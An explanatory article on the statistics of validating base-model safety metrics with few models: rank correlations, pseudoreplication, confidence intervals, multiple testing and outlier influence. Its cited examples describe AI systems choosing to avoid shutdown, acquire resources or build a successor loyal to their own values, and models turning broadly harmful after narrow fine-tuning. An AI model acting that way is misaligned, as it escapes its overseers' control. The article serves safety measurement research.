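# Validating base-model safety metrics on few models: small samples, confounding by scale, and model families

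## What it means to validate a base-model safety metric

Developers train a large language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has had no dedicated training as an assistant. Post-training turns the base model into a deployed product, usually through supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, optimization against preference judgments, and reinforcement learning. Most safety evaluations test the finished product. A measurement on the base model would come earlier, before the developer has paid for post-training and while the developer can still change the pretraining data. The measurement is useful if it predicts how the model behaves after post-training, and validating it means checking whether it does.

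### One metric and one outcome

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) uses 4,174 short scenarios, each with an aligned option and a misaligned one designed to be tempting, such as by letting the AI avoid shutdown or acquire resources. In one scenario, the model designs its own successor and can make it faithful either to the developers' specification or to the model's own values. The prompt tells the base model that it is an AI and ends where the letter of the chosen option should follow. On the 2,671 scenarios drawn from articles, a 6.9-billion-parameter base model trained on ordinary web text picked the misaligned option 45% of the time. After post-training, the same model picked it 41% of the time on the same scenarios, with the system prompt "You are an AI assistant."

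The 45% is the *metric*, the safety score taken on the base model, and the 41% is the *outcome*, the behavior of the same model after post-training. Both numbers depend on how the question is asked. When the system prompt described a "helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant, the post-trained model's rate was 34%, so a validation study has to specify its prompts to define the outcome. The metric and outcome can also come from different tests. For example, the metric could be a score computed from a base model's internal activations, and the outcome could be the rate at which the post-trained model complies with harmful requests.

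One such pair cannot validate the metric, because it shows only how a single model changed. Testing whether a base model that starts at 30% would end up below one that starts at 45% requires several base models.

### One row per base model

The usual test uses a table with *n* rows, one for each base model, and columns for the metric and the outcome. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, published a very small table of this kind for capability rather than safety. They measured how often base models could repair real software bugs without any assistant training, then fine-tuned four of those models on the same 70,000 examples and measured again.

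| Base model | Tasks solved before fine-tuning (%) | Tasks solved after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 7.12 | 18.70 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.38 | 19.60 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.85 | 24.60 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.23 | 37.47 |

The models rank in the same order in both columns. Qin and colleagues treat this only as a consistency check, because there are so few models and post-training can have large effects of its own.

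Tables like this are short mainly because pretraining is expensive. Each model in Tice and colleagues' suite took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia H100 data-center chips, so a dozen would take about 240,000, and these models have only 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models. The team could not afford to repeat even one run with a different random seed. Most researchers therefore use base models that others have released, and the supply of those is limited. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, sell access to their finished assistants but do not publish the underlying base weights.

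Every model also has to be post-trained with the same recipe, which adds work for each one. Qin and colleagues tested six base models and carried only four through fine-tuning. Using each developer's own chat version as the outcome would avoid this work, but it would mix differences between base models with differences between post-training recipes, which can be large. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) compares Llama 3.1-70B with Hermes 3.1, which has the same base weights and different post-training. Across 15 outcomes, the preferences of the two correlate at 0.05, while Llama's correlate at 0.57 to 0.60 with those of three models that share none of its weights. Some of that contrast is probably noise, since Hermes gave a scorable answer to only 37% of the calls and correlates weakly with every model in the comparison. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume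 that a chat model inherits its preferences from its base weights.

### Three correlation coefficients

A correlation coefficient condenses the table into one number between −1 and 1. The most familiar is Pearson's *r*. Write x for a model's metric, y for its outcome, and x̄ and ȳ for the column averages:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

The sums run over the models. A model adds a positive term to the numerator if its values in the two columns are both above average or both below, and a negative term if one is above and the other below. Pearson's *r* reaches 1 only when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, so it depends on the distances between the scores as well as their order.

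Spearman's rho discards the distances. It replaces each score by its rank within its column and then takes Pearson's coefficient of the ranks. When no two models tie, the calculation reduces to

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical orders make every d zero and rho 1, and exactly reversed orders give −1. Squaring makes large displacements expensive: one model that is four places out costs as much as sixteen models that are one place out.

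Kendall's tau works on pairs of models. Among n models there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A pair is concordant if the model with the higher metric also has the higher outcome, and discordant if it has the lower one. With C concordant and D discordant pairs and no ties,

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Unlike rho, tau converts directly to the share of pairs that the metric orders correctly, which is (1 + τ)/2. A tau of 0.5 therefore means that the metric orders three in four pairs correctly. Tau is usually closer to zero than rho on the same data, so a tau from one study cannot be compared directly with a rho from another.

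In the table of Qin and colleagues, rho and tau are both 1. Pearson's *r*, computed from the same percentages, is 0.97 because the relationship is not perfectly linear. From the second model to the third, the base score rises by 14 points and the fine-tuned score by only 5. That difference between the coefficients is harmless, but the choice of coefficient can also determine whether a result is statistically significant. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) relates a score taken from the internal activations of 14 models to how often each complies with harmful prompts. Pearson's *r* is −0.55 with a p-value of 0.043, which is significant by the conventional threshold of 0.05, but Spearman's rho is −0.42 with a p-value of 0.13, which is not. (The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least that strong if the two quantities were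 unrelated.)

Rank coefficients are usually better for validation, because the practical question tends to be which of several models is worse. There is also seldom reason to expect a linear relationship between a questionnaire score and a rate of harmful behavior.

### Twelve invented models

The data below are invented. They describe twelve base models from four families, A to D, each with a small, a medium and a large model. A family is a set of models from one developer that share most of their data, architecture and training recipe. The rows are ordered from least to most training compute. The metric is the rate of misaligned choices before post-training, and the outcome is the rate after it, as in the example from Tice and colleagues. Rank 1 is the lowest rate.

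| Compute order | Model | Metric rank | Outcome rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A small | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | B small | 1 | 4 | −3 | 9 |
| 3 | C small | 5 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| 4 | D small | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | A medium | 4 | 7 | −3 | 9 |
| 6 | B medium | 8 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| 7 | C medium | 6 | 10 | −4 | 16 |
| 8 | D medium | 9 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| 9 | A large | 7 | 8 | −1 | 1 |
| 10 | B large | 11 | 12 | −1 | 1 |
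| 11 | C large | 12 | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| 12 | D large | 10 | 11 | −1 | 1 |

The last column sums to 82, and n(n² − 1) is 12 × 143 = 1,716. Spearman's rho is therefore 1 − (6 × 82)/1,716, or 0.71. There are 66 pairs of models, 49 concordant and 17 discordant, so Kendall's tau is (49 − 17)/66, or 0.48. If someone picked two of these models at random and used the metric to guess which would be worse after post-training, they would be right 74% of the time.

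### What counts as an observation

If each of the twelve models had answered 2,671 questions, together they would have produced over 32,000 answers before post-training and as many again after it. The sample size would still be 12, because each model contributes one row.

Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, distinguishes three units that are easy to confuse. The unit of observation is a single response to a single item. The experimental unit is the smallest entity that researchers sample or manipulate independently, which is the model in a comparison of several models. The unit of analysis is the level at which researchers draw the inference. Querying each model twenty times and averaging the answers gives twenty observations but only one unit of analysis per model.

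A model's score is typically the mean over its questions, and *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) defines it this way. For yes-or-no answers with rate p over N independent questions, the standard error of that mean is √(p(1 − p)/N). At a rate of 45% and 2,671 questions, it is about one percentage point, and four times as many questions would halve it. Noise in either column changes the order of models with similar scores and pulls the correlation toward zero. More questions, repeated sampling with new seeds, and repeated post-training runs from one base model all reduce this noise, but they don't add rows, so they change almost nothing once the error is small compared with the gaps between models.

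Counting such repeats as separate rows is *pseudoreplication*. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) illustrates it with a researcher who draws two rats from a population whose true average on some test is 50 and measures each rat ten times. Treating the measurements as 20 independent data points gives a 95% confidence interval for the population average of 32.9 to 40.2, which is too narrow and excludes the true average. Averaging each rat's measurements first, so that each rat contributes one number, gives an interval from −46.3 to 119.4. This interval is correct but so wide that it is almost useless, because two animals provide very little information about a population. Measuring each rat a hundred times would give more precise averages for those two rats but leave the interval about as wide.

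The invented table shows how the same mistake would enter a validation study. If ten prompt wordings each produced the same ranks, every row would appear ten times. Rho would stay at 0.71, but a program that counted 120 rows would report a standard error less than a third as large as the one for 12 rows, even though the copies add no information about other models. Real prompt variants differ slightly from one another, which makes the problem harder to notice but doesn't remove it.

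Biologists have had rules for decades about what counts toward sample size, and they still get it wrong. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?*, surveyed experiments that treated parent animals and measured their offspring. They found pseudoreplication in 46% of the studies and correct replication in 22%; the rest gave too little information to judge. Some language-model studies correctly use the number of models as the sample size when they test for patterns across models. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of clinical omissions, includes a table based on 2,484 graded actions, but it reports N = 5 for its test of whether the intensity of safety training predicts a gap in model behavior, because the ranking included five models. *MTI* (2026), which profiles the temperament of AI agents, likewise reports n as nine or ten for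 its correlations across models.

### Three claims that one correlation may have to carry

Lin argues that the evidence a study needs depends on how ambitious its claim is. For base-model metrics, "the metric predicts the outcome" can express at least three different claims.

The least demanding claim is that the metric ranks released models by the safety outcome it is meant to predict. A regulator who has time to examine only a few of a batch of new base models might rely on this claim, and so might a company choosing which base model to build on. Neither needs to know why the metric and the outcome agree, but both need the agreement to hold for new models. That is plausible only if the new models resemble those used to validate the metric.

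A developer with a fixed budget also needs the metric to rank models of equal scale, where scale means parameter count, training compute or both. Suppose the developer has trained two models of the same size on different data mixtures and wants to continue with the safer one. If large models tend to score high on both the metric and the safety outcome it is meant to predict, and small models low, the metric can correlate well with the outcome across all released models merely by distinguishing large from small. Parameter count would then give the same ranking without the metric, and the metric would not help the developer choose between the two models.

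The strongest claim is that changing pretraining to improve the metric also improves the outcome. A laboratory assumes this when it filters its data to lower a base model's misaligned rate and expects the final assistant to be safer. A correlation across released models is weak support for the claim, since those models differ in many other ways. A developer could also add the test scenarios to the pretraining text with the right answers attached, which would probably improve the metric but might not change behavior in any other situation. Tice and colleagues tested the claim directly by pretraining models that differ only in what their training text says about AI and then post-training them identically.

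Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for another. A change to the data might make the final model safer by a few points while the metric ranks released models badly, because differences between developers are much larger than that effect. Or the metric might rank released models well for years and still be useless as a target. The rho of 0.71 in the invented table is compatible with all three claims being true and with all three being false.

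## How uncertain a rank correlation from a dozen models is

The invented metric's rho of 0.71 comes from one particular set of twelve models. Had the same developers used other random seeds or slightly different data, they would have produced twelve different models and a different rho. The size of the possible difference depends mainly on n, and at n = 12 rho could have been very different.

### Counting the possible orderings

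An exact permutation test gives a p-value for the correlation. If the metric is unrelated to the outcome, then with the models sorted by metric, every order of their outcome ranks is equally likely. A computer can calculate rho for every possible order, and the p-value is the share of orders that give a correlation at least as strong as the observed one. The test does not require the scores to follow a bell curve, but it does treat the models as interchangeable, which is doubtful when several come from one developer.

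Four models have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders. One of these matches the metric perfectly and one reverses it perfectly. A two-sided test counts both, because a strong correlation in either direction would matter. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/24, or 0.083, so four models can never give a two-sided result below 0.05, however good the metric is. Even the perfect agreement in the table of Qin and colleagues has a p-value of 0.083. A researcher who predicts a positive correlation in advance may count only the perfect match and report 1/24, or 0.042, but a single swapped pair would raise the p-value above 0.05.

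| Models | Possible orders | Smallest rho significant at 5%, two-sided |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | none |
| 5 | 120 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 720 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 0.65 |
| 12 | 479,001,600 | 0.59 |

The correlation in the twelve-model example is above its threshold of 0.59 but just below the 1% threshold of 0.73, so its p-value is a little over 0.01.

*IatroBench* contains a test at the low end of this table. It used finished chat models, but the statistics are the same as for base models. Before running the models, the author used public information to rank them by how intensively their developers had trained them for safety. He predicted that more training would go with a larger gap between what a model withholds from a patient and what it withholds from a doctor with the same case. He excluded one of the six models, as planned, because it returned many empty answers.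 From the least to the most safety-trained, the gaps for the remaining five were 0.38, 0.37, 0.18, 0.31 and 0.65. The squared rank differences sum to 18, so rho is 0.10.

Of the 120 possible orders of the five models, 57 give a rho of 0.10 or more, which gives the reported one-sided p-value of 0.475. A p-value below 0.05 would have required a rho of about 0.90. Only five orders reach that: the predicted one and the four that swap one pair of neighbors in it.

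This result is weak evidence against the prediction, too. An equivalence test could not rule out correlations stronger than 0.30 in either direction (p = 0.38), and the 90% interval for rho ran from −0.79 to 0.85. The data from five models were compatible with a strong positive relationship, a strong negative one, or none at all.

### From a correlation to an interval

A p-value is used to judge whether the correlation could be zero. A developer deciding whether to rely on a metric needs to know how large the correlation might be, which is usually expressed as a 95% confidence interval. If the study were repeated many times with new models, 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true correlation, meaning the one that an unlimited number of comparable models would give.

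Adding and subtracting the same margin on either side of rho does not work well, because rho cannot exceed 1. If the true value is 0.7, an estimate can be too high by at most 0.3 but too low by much more. R. A. Fisher's transformation removes most of this lopsidedness by stretching the scale near its ends:

z = ½ ln[(1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)]

A rho of 0.7 becomes a z of 0.87, 0.9 becomes 1.47, and 0.99 becomes 2.65. On the new scale, the errors are roughly symmetric and follow a bell curve. For Pearson's *r*, their variance is about 1/(n − 3). Rank correlations need a correction, and Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, give the constants that Bonett and Wright worked out. For Spearman's rho, the variance of z is

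(1 + ρ²/2) / (n − 3)

In the twelve-model example, rho is 0.713 and z is 0.894. The variance of z is (1 + 0.509/2)/9, or 0.139, so the standard error is 0.373. The 95% interval for z extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 0.162 to 1.626. Converting back with ρ = tanh(z) gives correlations from 0.16 to 0.93. The data are therefore consistent with both a metric that orders models almost perfectly and one that barely helps.

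The same calculation for an observed rho of 0.7 shows how slowly more models improve matters.

| Models | 95% interval for an observed rho of 0.7 | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.59 to 0.98 | 1.57 |
| 8 | −0.11 to 0.95 | 1.06 |
| 12 | 0.14 to 0.92 | 0.78 |
| 30 | 0.42 to 0.86 | 0.44 |
| 60 | 0.52 to 0.82 | 0.30 |

The standard error shrinks with the square root of n − 3, so halving it takes about four times as many models. Pretraining sixty models like those of Tice and colleagues would take about 1.2 million H100 hours. The rows for five and eight models are less reliable than the others, because the formula is an approximation that improves with n and assumes roughly normal data.

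For Kendall's tau, the variance of z is 0.437/(n − 4), whatever the value of tau. The example's tau of 0.48 has an interval from 0.07 to 0.76, so the true share of correctly ordered pairs could be anywhere from 54% to 88%, compared with 50% by chance.

Intervals in published work are just as wide. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) checked whether average scores on a leaderboard for AI agents rank language models in the same order as four outside benchmarks do. Tau was 0.43 (interval −0.28 to 0.84) for a benchmark that shared seven models with the leaderboard, and 0.33 (−0.52 to 0.85) for one that shared six. Only the comparison with 20 models gave a usefully narrow interval, 0.31 to 0.75, with a tau of 0.57. The formula for tau reproduces all of these figures.

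Small studies also miss metrics that work. By the approximation above, if a metric's true rho is 0.5, a study of twelve models has only about a 36% chance of reaching the 0.59 needed for significance. At a true rho of 0.7, the chance is about 70%. A nonsignificant result from a dozen models is therefore a poor reason to abandon a metric.

### Resampling models, prompts or both

Many researchers prefer to compute the interval with the bootstrap, which uses simulation instead of the formula and doesn't require assuming a bell curve. A program randomly draws n items from the n in the data, with replacement, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. It recalculates the correlation, repeats this thousands of times, and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. The researcher must decide whether the items are models or prompts, because a validation study includes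 several models and scores each one on many prompts.

Deutsch and colleagues examined this choice for programs that summarize news articles. Their metrics are automatic scores for a summary, and their outcome is a human judgment of the same summary. The summarization programs correspond to base models, and the articles to prompts.

Resampling only the articles shows how much the correlation might change if the same systems summarized other articles of the same kind. In a base-model study, the corresponding interval describes the same twelve models on new prompts, and it can be very narrow if there are thousands of prompts. Resampling only the systems shows how much the correlation might change with other systems on the same articles. Resampling both allows for new systems and new articles, which fits the usual purpose of a metric because metrics are usually used to score new systems on new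 inputs.

With both resampled, the interval for ROUGE-2's Kendall's tau was −0.09 to 0.84 on a set of 16 systems. ROUGE-2, which belongs to the most widely used family of metrics in the field, scores a summary by the two-word sequences it shares with a human-written reference. At the lower limit, the metric would put more than half of the pairs of systems in the wrong order. On an older data set with 58 systems, the interval was 0.49 to 0.74.

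To see which variant to trust, the team randomly split the systems and the articles into halves. They calculated a 95% interval from one half, checked whether it contained the correlation in the other, and repeated this 1,000 times. For the 16-system set, which left eight systems in each half, intervals from resampling articles contained the other half's correlation 70% of the time. The figure was 81% for resampling systems, 87% for Fisher's formula, and 98% for resampling both.

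Deutsch and colleagues take 95% as the target and conclude that resampling both systems and articles is best. That target is too high for a confidence interval, because the correlation in the other half has sampling error of its own. The difference between the halves has about 1.4 times the standard error of either, so a correct 95% interval should contain the other half's value only about 83% of the time. By that standard, resampling systems alone and Fisher's formula are both about right on this data set. Resampling both systems and articles gives intervals that are too wide for the true correlation, though they are reasonable prediction intervals for the correlation in another eight systems. Resampling articles alone fails by either standard. It did worst on all three data sets, which suggests that the choice of systems contributes more uncertainty than the choice of articles.

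A follow-up, *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022), tested the effect of extra prompts by scoring each system automatically on all 11,490 articles in a test set instead of the 100 that people had judged. The variance of the automatic scores fell by around 99%. The intervals for the correlation, calculated by resampling articles, narrowed by 51% on average for the 16-system set and by 16% for another set with 25 systems. Much of the remaining width came from the human judgments, which still covered only 100 articles. The same limit would apply to a safety study that put thousands of multiple-choice questions to the base model but estimated the outcome from a few dozen agent tasks. The paper's intervals also leave out the uncertainty from having only 16 or 25 systems, because the resampling held the systems fixed.

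### Why the bootstrap struggles with six to twelve models

Resampling the models looks like the honest choice, but it works badly when there are so few. A resample of twelve contains about eight different models on average, and a resample of six contains about four. The simulated studies are thus even smaller than the real one, and they fill the gaps with exact copies. Six models allow only 462 distinct resamples, so the ends of the interval depend on a few lopsided combinations. No resample can contain a model unlike those already in the table, although an unusual new model is exactly what might overturn the result. (Dropping each model in turn, which the next section covers, examines the influence of single models more directly.)

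Hardy and colleagues bootstrapped over models to compare the simple leaderboard average with a statistically adjusted score. Because some of their comparisons had only six or seven models, they call the intervals exploratory and not reliably calibrated. The intervals do look unreliable, since the six-model interval for the difference between the two Kendall coefficients ran from −1.23 to exactly 0.00, and one of the two seven-model intervals also ended at exactly 0.00. These zeros probably result from having so few models. When a resample contains few distinct models, both scores often put them in the same order, which makes the difference exactly zero.

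A percentile interval can go wrong in another way when the correlation is high. *RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui and Perera, 2026), a company preprint, ranked 12 language models on their forecasts of the effects of changes at simulated bank call centers, such as adding evening staff. It then compared this ranking with the models' ranking on 33 real organizational changes. Rho was 0.92, with a 95% interval from 0.50 to 0.92, so the upper limit equals the estimate.

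Siddiqui and Perera explain that rho was already near its maximum, so resampling could lower it much more than it could raise it. Taken literally, the interval would mean that the true correlation is almost certainly no higher than the observed one, but nothing in the data shows this. Resampling adds noise to rankings that were already noisy, and noise usually lowers a high correlation.

The interval also doesn't include uncertainty from the choice of models, because the program resampled the 33 real changes but kept the same 12 models and the same benchmark ranking. Bonett and Wright's formula, which does account for that uncertainty, gives an interval of 0.67 to 0.98 for a rho of 0.92 with n = 12. An interval that covered both sources of uncertainty would be wider still. The paper's permutation test, with a one-sided p-value of 0.0002, is good evidence that the two rankings are related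 but weak evidence of how closely.

Lin recommends resampling whole language models to check whether a result is robust, but warns against treating this as the standard remedy when there are few of them. Lin says multilevel models, which estimate variation between and within language models at the same time, also need around 20 or more language models for stable estimates. For six to twelve, the most defensible report is an exact p-value and the formula-based interval, with a sentence on what each leaves out.

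### Trying many metrics on the same models

All of these calculations assume that the researcher chose one metric before looking at the outcomes. In practice, the researcher can create many candidate metrics for a base model by varying the questionnaire, the internal layer from which activations are read, or the way answers are turned into a score. Testing each candidate takes little work compared with training and post-training the models, which is already done.

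A useless metric has a 5% chance of a significant correlation. Among twenty independent useless metrics, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If only positive correlations count as success, the chance is still 40%. These figures hold even though all twenty metrics share the same twelve models and the same outcome column, as long as the metrics are unrelated to one another.

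In practice, candidate metrics usually overlap. Five prompt wordings, two scoring rules and two correlation coefficients make 20 attempts at essentially one metric. Because their results rise and fall together, the chance of a false success is below the 64% for independent attempts. It is still above 5%, but readers can't work out how far above unless the researcher reports every attempt. Large searches over few systems are common in neighboring fields. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022) compared 50 automatic summarization metrics and variants on test sets with 8 to 12 systems each. That paper compared published metrics openly, but if a team searched as widely in private and reported only the best result, readers would not know about the search.

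The highest correlation among many metrics is also likely to be an overestimate, even if the metric is good. An observed correlation is the true one plus an error, and the top metric's error was probably large and positive. With twelve models, the best of twenty useless metrics exceeds a rho of about 0.55 half the time. With six models, it reaches 0.77 more often than not. If the twenty metrics were instead useful, each with a true rho of 0.4 and mostly independent errors, the best would typically show a rho of nearly 0.8 on twelve models, but its rho on another twelve would average only about 0.4.

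Significance thresholds cause a milder version of this with a single metric. With twelve models, rho must be at least 0.59 to count as significant, so if a metric's true rho is 0.5, every significant result overstates it. If journals and companies publish mainly the successes, the literature will overstate how well such metrics work.

Corrections for multiple testing limit the false successes. Lin advises naming a small family of main tests in advance and applying the Holm procedure, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on. For a larger exploratory set of fixed size, Lin suggests controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false results among those declared significant. Reports of an open-ended search should give intervals and make no claims of significance.

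These corrections make significance hard to reach when n is small. With 20 metrics, Holm's first threshold is 0.0025, which on twelve models requires a rho of roughly 0.8, so the example's 0.71 would fail. On six models, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/720, or 0.0028, so even a metric that ranks all six perfectly would fail. The corrections also leave the winning metric's estimated correlation inflated. To fix that, the researcher needs to test the metric on models that were not used to choose it.

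### The objection that the tested models are all there are

Some researchers would object to computing an interval at all, because nobody draws base models at random from a large pool. A team typically tests every suitable model that has public weights and that it can afford to run. If there are twelve, the team has tested the entire population, so the correlation has no sampling error, just as the average age has none in a census that records every resident. On this view, 0.71 is the correlation among existing models, and an interval from 0.16 to 0.93 describes random sampling that never took place.

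This is right as a statement about those twelve models. The only uncertainty left is measurement noise, and resampling the prompts captures the part that comes from the choice of prompts. Lin similarly advises treating comparisons between very few models as descriptions of the models tested, and basing any wider generalization on a well-defined population of questions. The permutation test also remains valid, since it tests only whether the metric and the outcome match more closely among these twelve than they would if paired at random.

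The outcomes of those twelve models are already known, so the metric is useful for base models that have not yet gone through post-training, and usually for ones that did not exist at the time of validation. Deutsch and colleagues make the same point about summarization, where researchers almost always apply a metric to systems other than those used to evaluate it. Once the claim extends to new models, the original twelve are a sample, even if nobody chose them at random. Different seeds, data mixtures and design decisions would have produced other models, and the correlation among those would not have been exactly 0.71.

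The confidence interval is too narrow for predicting the correlation a developer will see in the next few models, because it describes the long-run correlation over many comparable models. The correlation in a second set of twelve has its own sampling error, which widens the range by a factor of about 1.4 on Fisher's scale. In the example, the range for the next dozen models runs from −0.14 to 0.96. A metric that achieved 0.71 in its validation study could therefore show no correlation in the next one, even if nothing had changed.

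Even that range assumes that the new models resemble the old ones. Hardy and colleagues say their results extend to other models only as far as their sample represents them. They add that a benchmark distinguishes models less reliably when the models are close in ability. In the 2022 study by Deutsch and colleagues, ROUGE-1 (the single-word version of the score) agreed reasonably well with human judges over all pairs of systems, many of them far apart in quality. For pairs less than half a point apart on ROUGE-1, its correlation with human judgments was close to zero, and new summarization papers reported an average improvement of half a point. A developer choosing between two candidate base models of the same size may face a similarly close comparison, and an interval calculated from twelve widely spaced models will not show how much less reliable the metric is there.

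## How one or two models can decide the result

The interval for a correlation depends on how many models the researcher tested, but some models affect the correlation more than others. A single model whose values are far from the rest can produce most of a correlation, or hide one that exists among the others.

### Leverage and influence

Suppose four base models choose the misaligned option 10%, 10%, 20% and 20% of the time, and after post-training their rates are 10%, 20%, 10% and 20%. Each combination of low and high occurs once, so the metric doesn't predict the outcome, and Pearson's *r* is zero. Adding a fifth model with a rate of 60% both before and after raises *r* to 0.94, although the metric still doesn't predict the outcome among the first four. The fifth model suggests that the metric can identify a very bad model, which may be worth knowing, but it is a single case.

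*Leverage* measures how far a model's metric lies from the others. For a model with metric x,

h = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(x − x̄)²

where the sum runs over all the models. The average leverage is always 2/n, which is 0.4 for five models, and the maximum is 1. The fifth model's leverage is 0.95, so a straight line fitted to the data has to pass close to it wherever its outcome lies. *Influence* is how much the result changes when the researcher leaves a model out. It depends on the outcome as well as on the leverage.

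Rank correlations limit the influence of an extreme score, because even the most extreme score ranks only one place beyond the next. In this example, adding the fifth model raises Spearman's rho from zero to 0.56, while Pearson's *r* reaches 0.94. Taking logarithms also helps with quantities such as parameter count, which can vary a hundredfold.

### A narrow range hides a relationship

A correlation compares the trend in the outcome with the scatter around it. If the models have similar metrics, the trend has little room to show, while the scatter is as large as ever. Suppose that the relationship is a straight line with equal scatter everywhere, and that the correlation in a broad set of models is *r*. In a narrower set, whose metrics have only u times the standard deviation, the expected correlation is

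r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

A correlation of 0.7 falls to 0.44 when the spread of the metric halves, and to 0.24 when it shrinks to a quarter, even though the metric is no less accurate for any individual model. Conversely, a researcher can raise the correlation by adding a few very weak or very strong models.

In the twelve-model example, rho is 0.71 overall but −0.09 among the six models with metric ranks 4 to 9. Most of the agreement comes from the models at the ends. The three with the lowest metric values have outcome ranks 2, 3 and 4, and the three with the highest have 9, 11 and 12. The middle six give a developer no evidence that the metric works in that range, but they are too few to conclude that it fails there, since the interval for −0.09 runs from −0.84 to 0.78.

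### BLEU with and without the outliers

Machine translation has the best-documented case of this problem. BLEU, for many years the standard automatic score in the field, counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference. Researchers justified its use by correlating translation systems' BLEU scores with human ratings. In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) recalculated those correlations for a 2019 competition, with and without outlying systems.

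To find the outliers, they measured each system's distance from the median human rating and divided it by 1.483 times the median of those distances. They removed systems for which the result was above 2.5. The standard deviation would work less well because outliers inflate it, which makes them harder to detect. The rule uses only the human ratings. A system with an ordinary human rating and an unusual BLEU score may reveal an error in the metric, and removing it would make the metric look better than it is.

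| Language pair and metric | Systems, all → without outliers | Pearson's *r*, all → without outliers |
|---|---|---|
| English–German, BLEU | 22 → 20 | 0.97 → 0.81 |
| English–Kazakh, BLEU | 11 → 9 | 0.85 → 0.58 |
| Gujarati–English, BLEU | 11 → 10 | 0.83 → 0.97 |
| Lithuanian–English, BLEU | 11 → 10 | 0.96 → 0.97 |
| English–German, YiSi-2 | 22 → 20 | 0.92 → −0.01 |

YiSi-2, a metric that compares a translation directly with the source text, had an apparently excellent correlation in English–German that came entirely from two of the 22 systems. With all the systems included, BLEU's correlation of 0.97 was close to the 0.99 of two newer metrics, YiSi-1 and ESIM. Without the two outliers, YiSi-1 and ESIM stayed above 0.9, while BLEU's correlation was still substantial but no longer close to theirs. When Mathur and colleagues repeatedly drew ten English–German systems at random, every metric's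 correlation exceeded 0.97 whenever the draw included the most extreme system, so anyone validating the metrics on such a draw would have approved them all.

Removing an outlier can also raise a correlation. In Gujarati–English, most metrics scored one bad system too highly, and BLEU's correlation improved when that system was removed. Mathur and colleagues therefore warn against reporting only the correlation without outliers. The warning applies even more strongly to safety metrics, because a developer most needs to detect a model that behaves far worse than the others after post-training. The correlations with and without outliers are both informative, and a scatter plot of a dozen points shows details that they omit.

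Correlations among similar systems were also unstable in the same competition. For German–English, BLEU agreed perfectly with human ratings on the systems ranked second to fifth. On the top four, which include the first system instead of the fifth, the correlation was −1. An earlier analysis had found that metrics worked poorly on the best systems and suggested that metrics fail when translation quality is high. Mathur and colleagues slid a fixed-size window along the whole ranking and found similar swings at every level. They concluded that the small number of systems and their close scores could explain much of the pattern.

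### Are larger models more prone to emergent misalignment?

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They used the term *emergent misalignment* for this kind of broad misbehavior after fine-tuning on a narrow bad task. If larger models are more prone to it, developers can use parameter count as a safety metric before any post-training. Three studies have tested for this relationship in eight to thirteen models each, and their main results disagree.

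Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, report the strongest relationship. They took GPT-4o and twelve open models of 4 to 671 billion parameters, and trained one copy of each on insecure code and another on secure code. The copies then completed sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and another language model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. They measured emergent misalignment as the secure copy's average score minus the insecure copy's. This difference had a correlation of 0.67 with model size (p = 0.012). With thirteen models, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.19 to 0.89.

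The model-by-model results in the paper's appendix give a slightly different figure. Averaging the two training seeds and using the paper's estimate of 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o gives an *r* of 0.75 with the logarithm of size. Spearman's rho is 0.76, compared with the published 0.65. The plain parameter count gives 0.79, so the choice between plain and logarithmic size does not explain the discrepancy. The recalculated correlations are stronger than the published ones, but they depend just as much on a few models:

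| Models left out | Models remaining | *r* with log size |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o | 11 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and its base version | 11 | 0.61 |
| All three of these | 10 | 0.49 |
| These three and Qwen3-235B | 9 | 0.34 |

The last row contains every model of 120 billion parameters or fewer. Its interval runs from −0.42 to 0.82, which is compatible with no relationship among the smaller models. Applying the translation study's outlier rule to the alignment differences removes exactly the three models in the fourth row. Those three are nearly a quarter of the data, so they may be a group with something in common rather than stray points.

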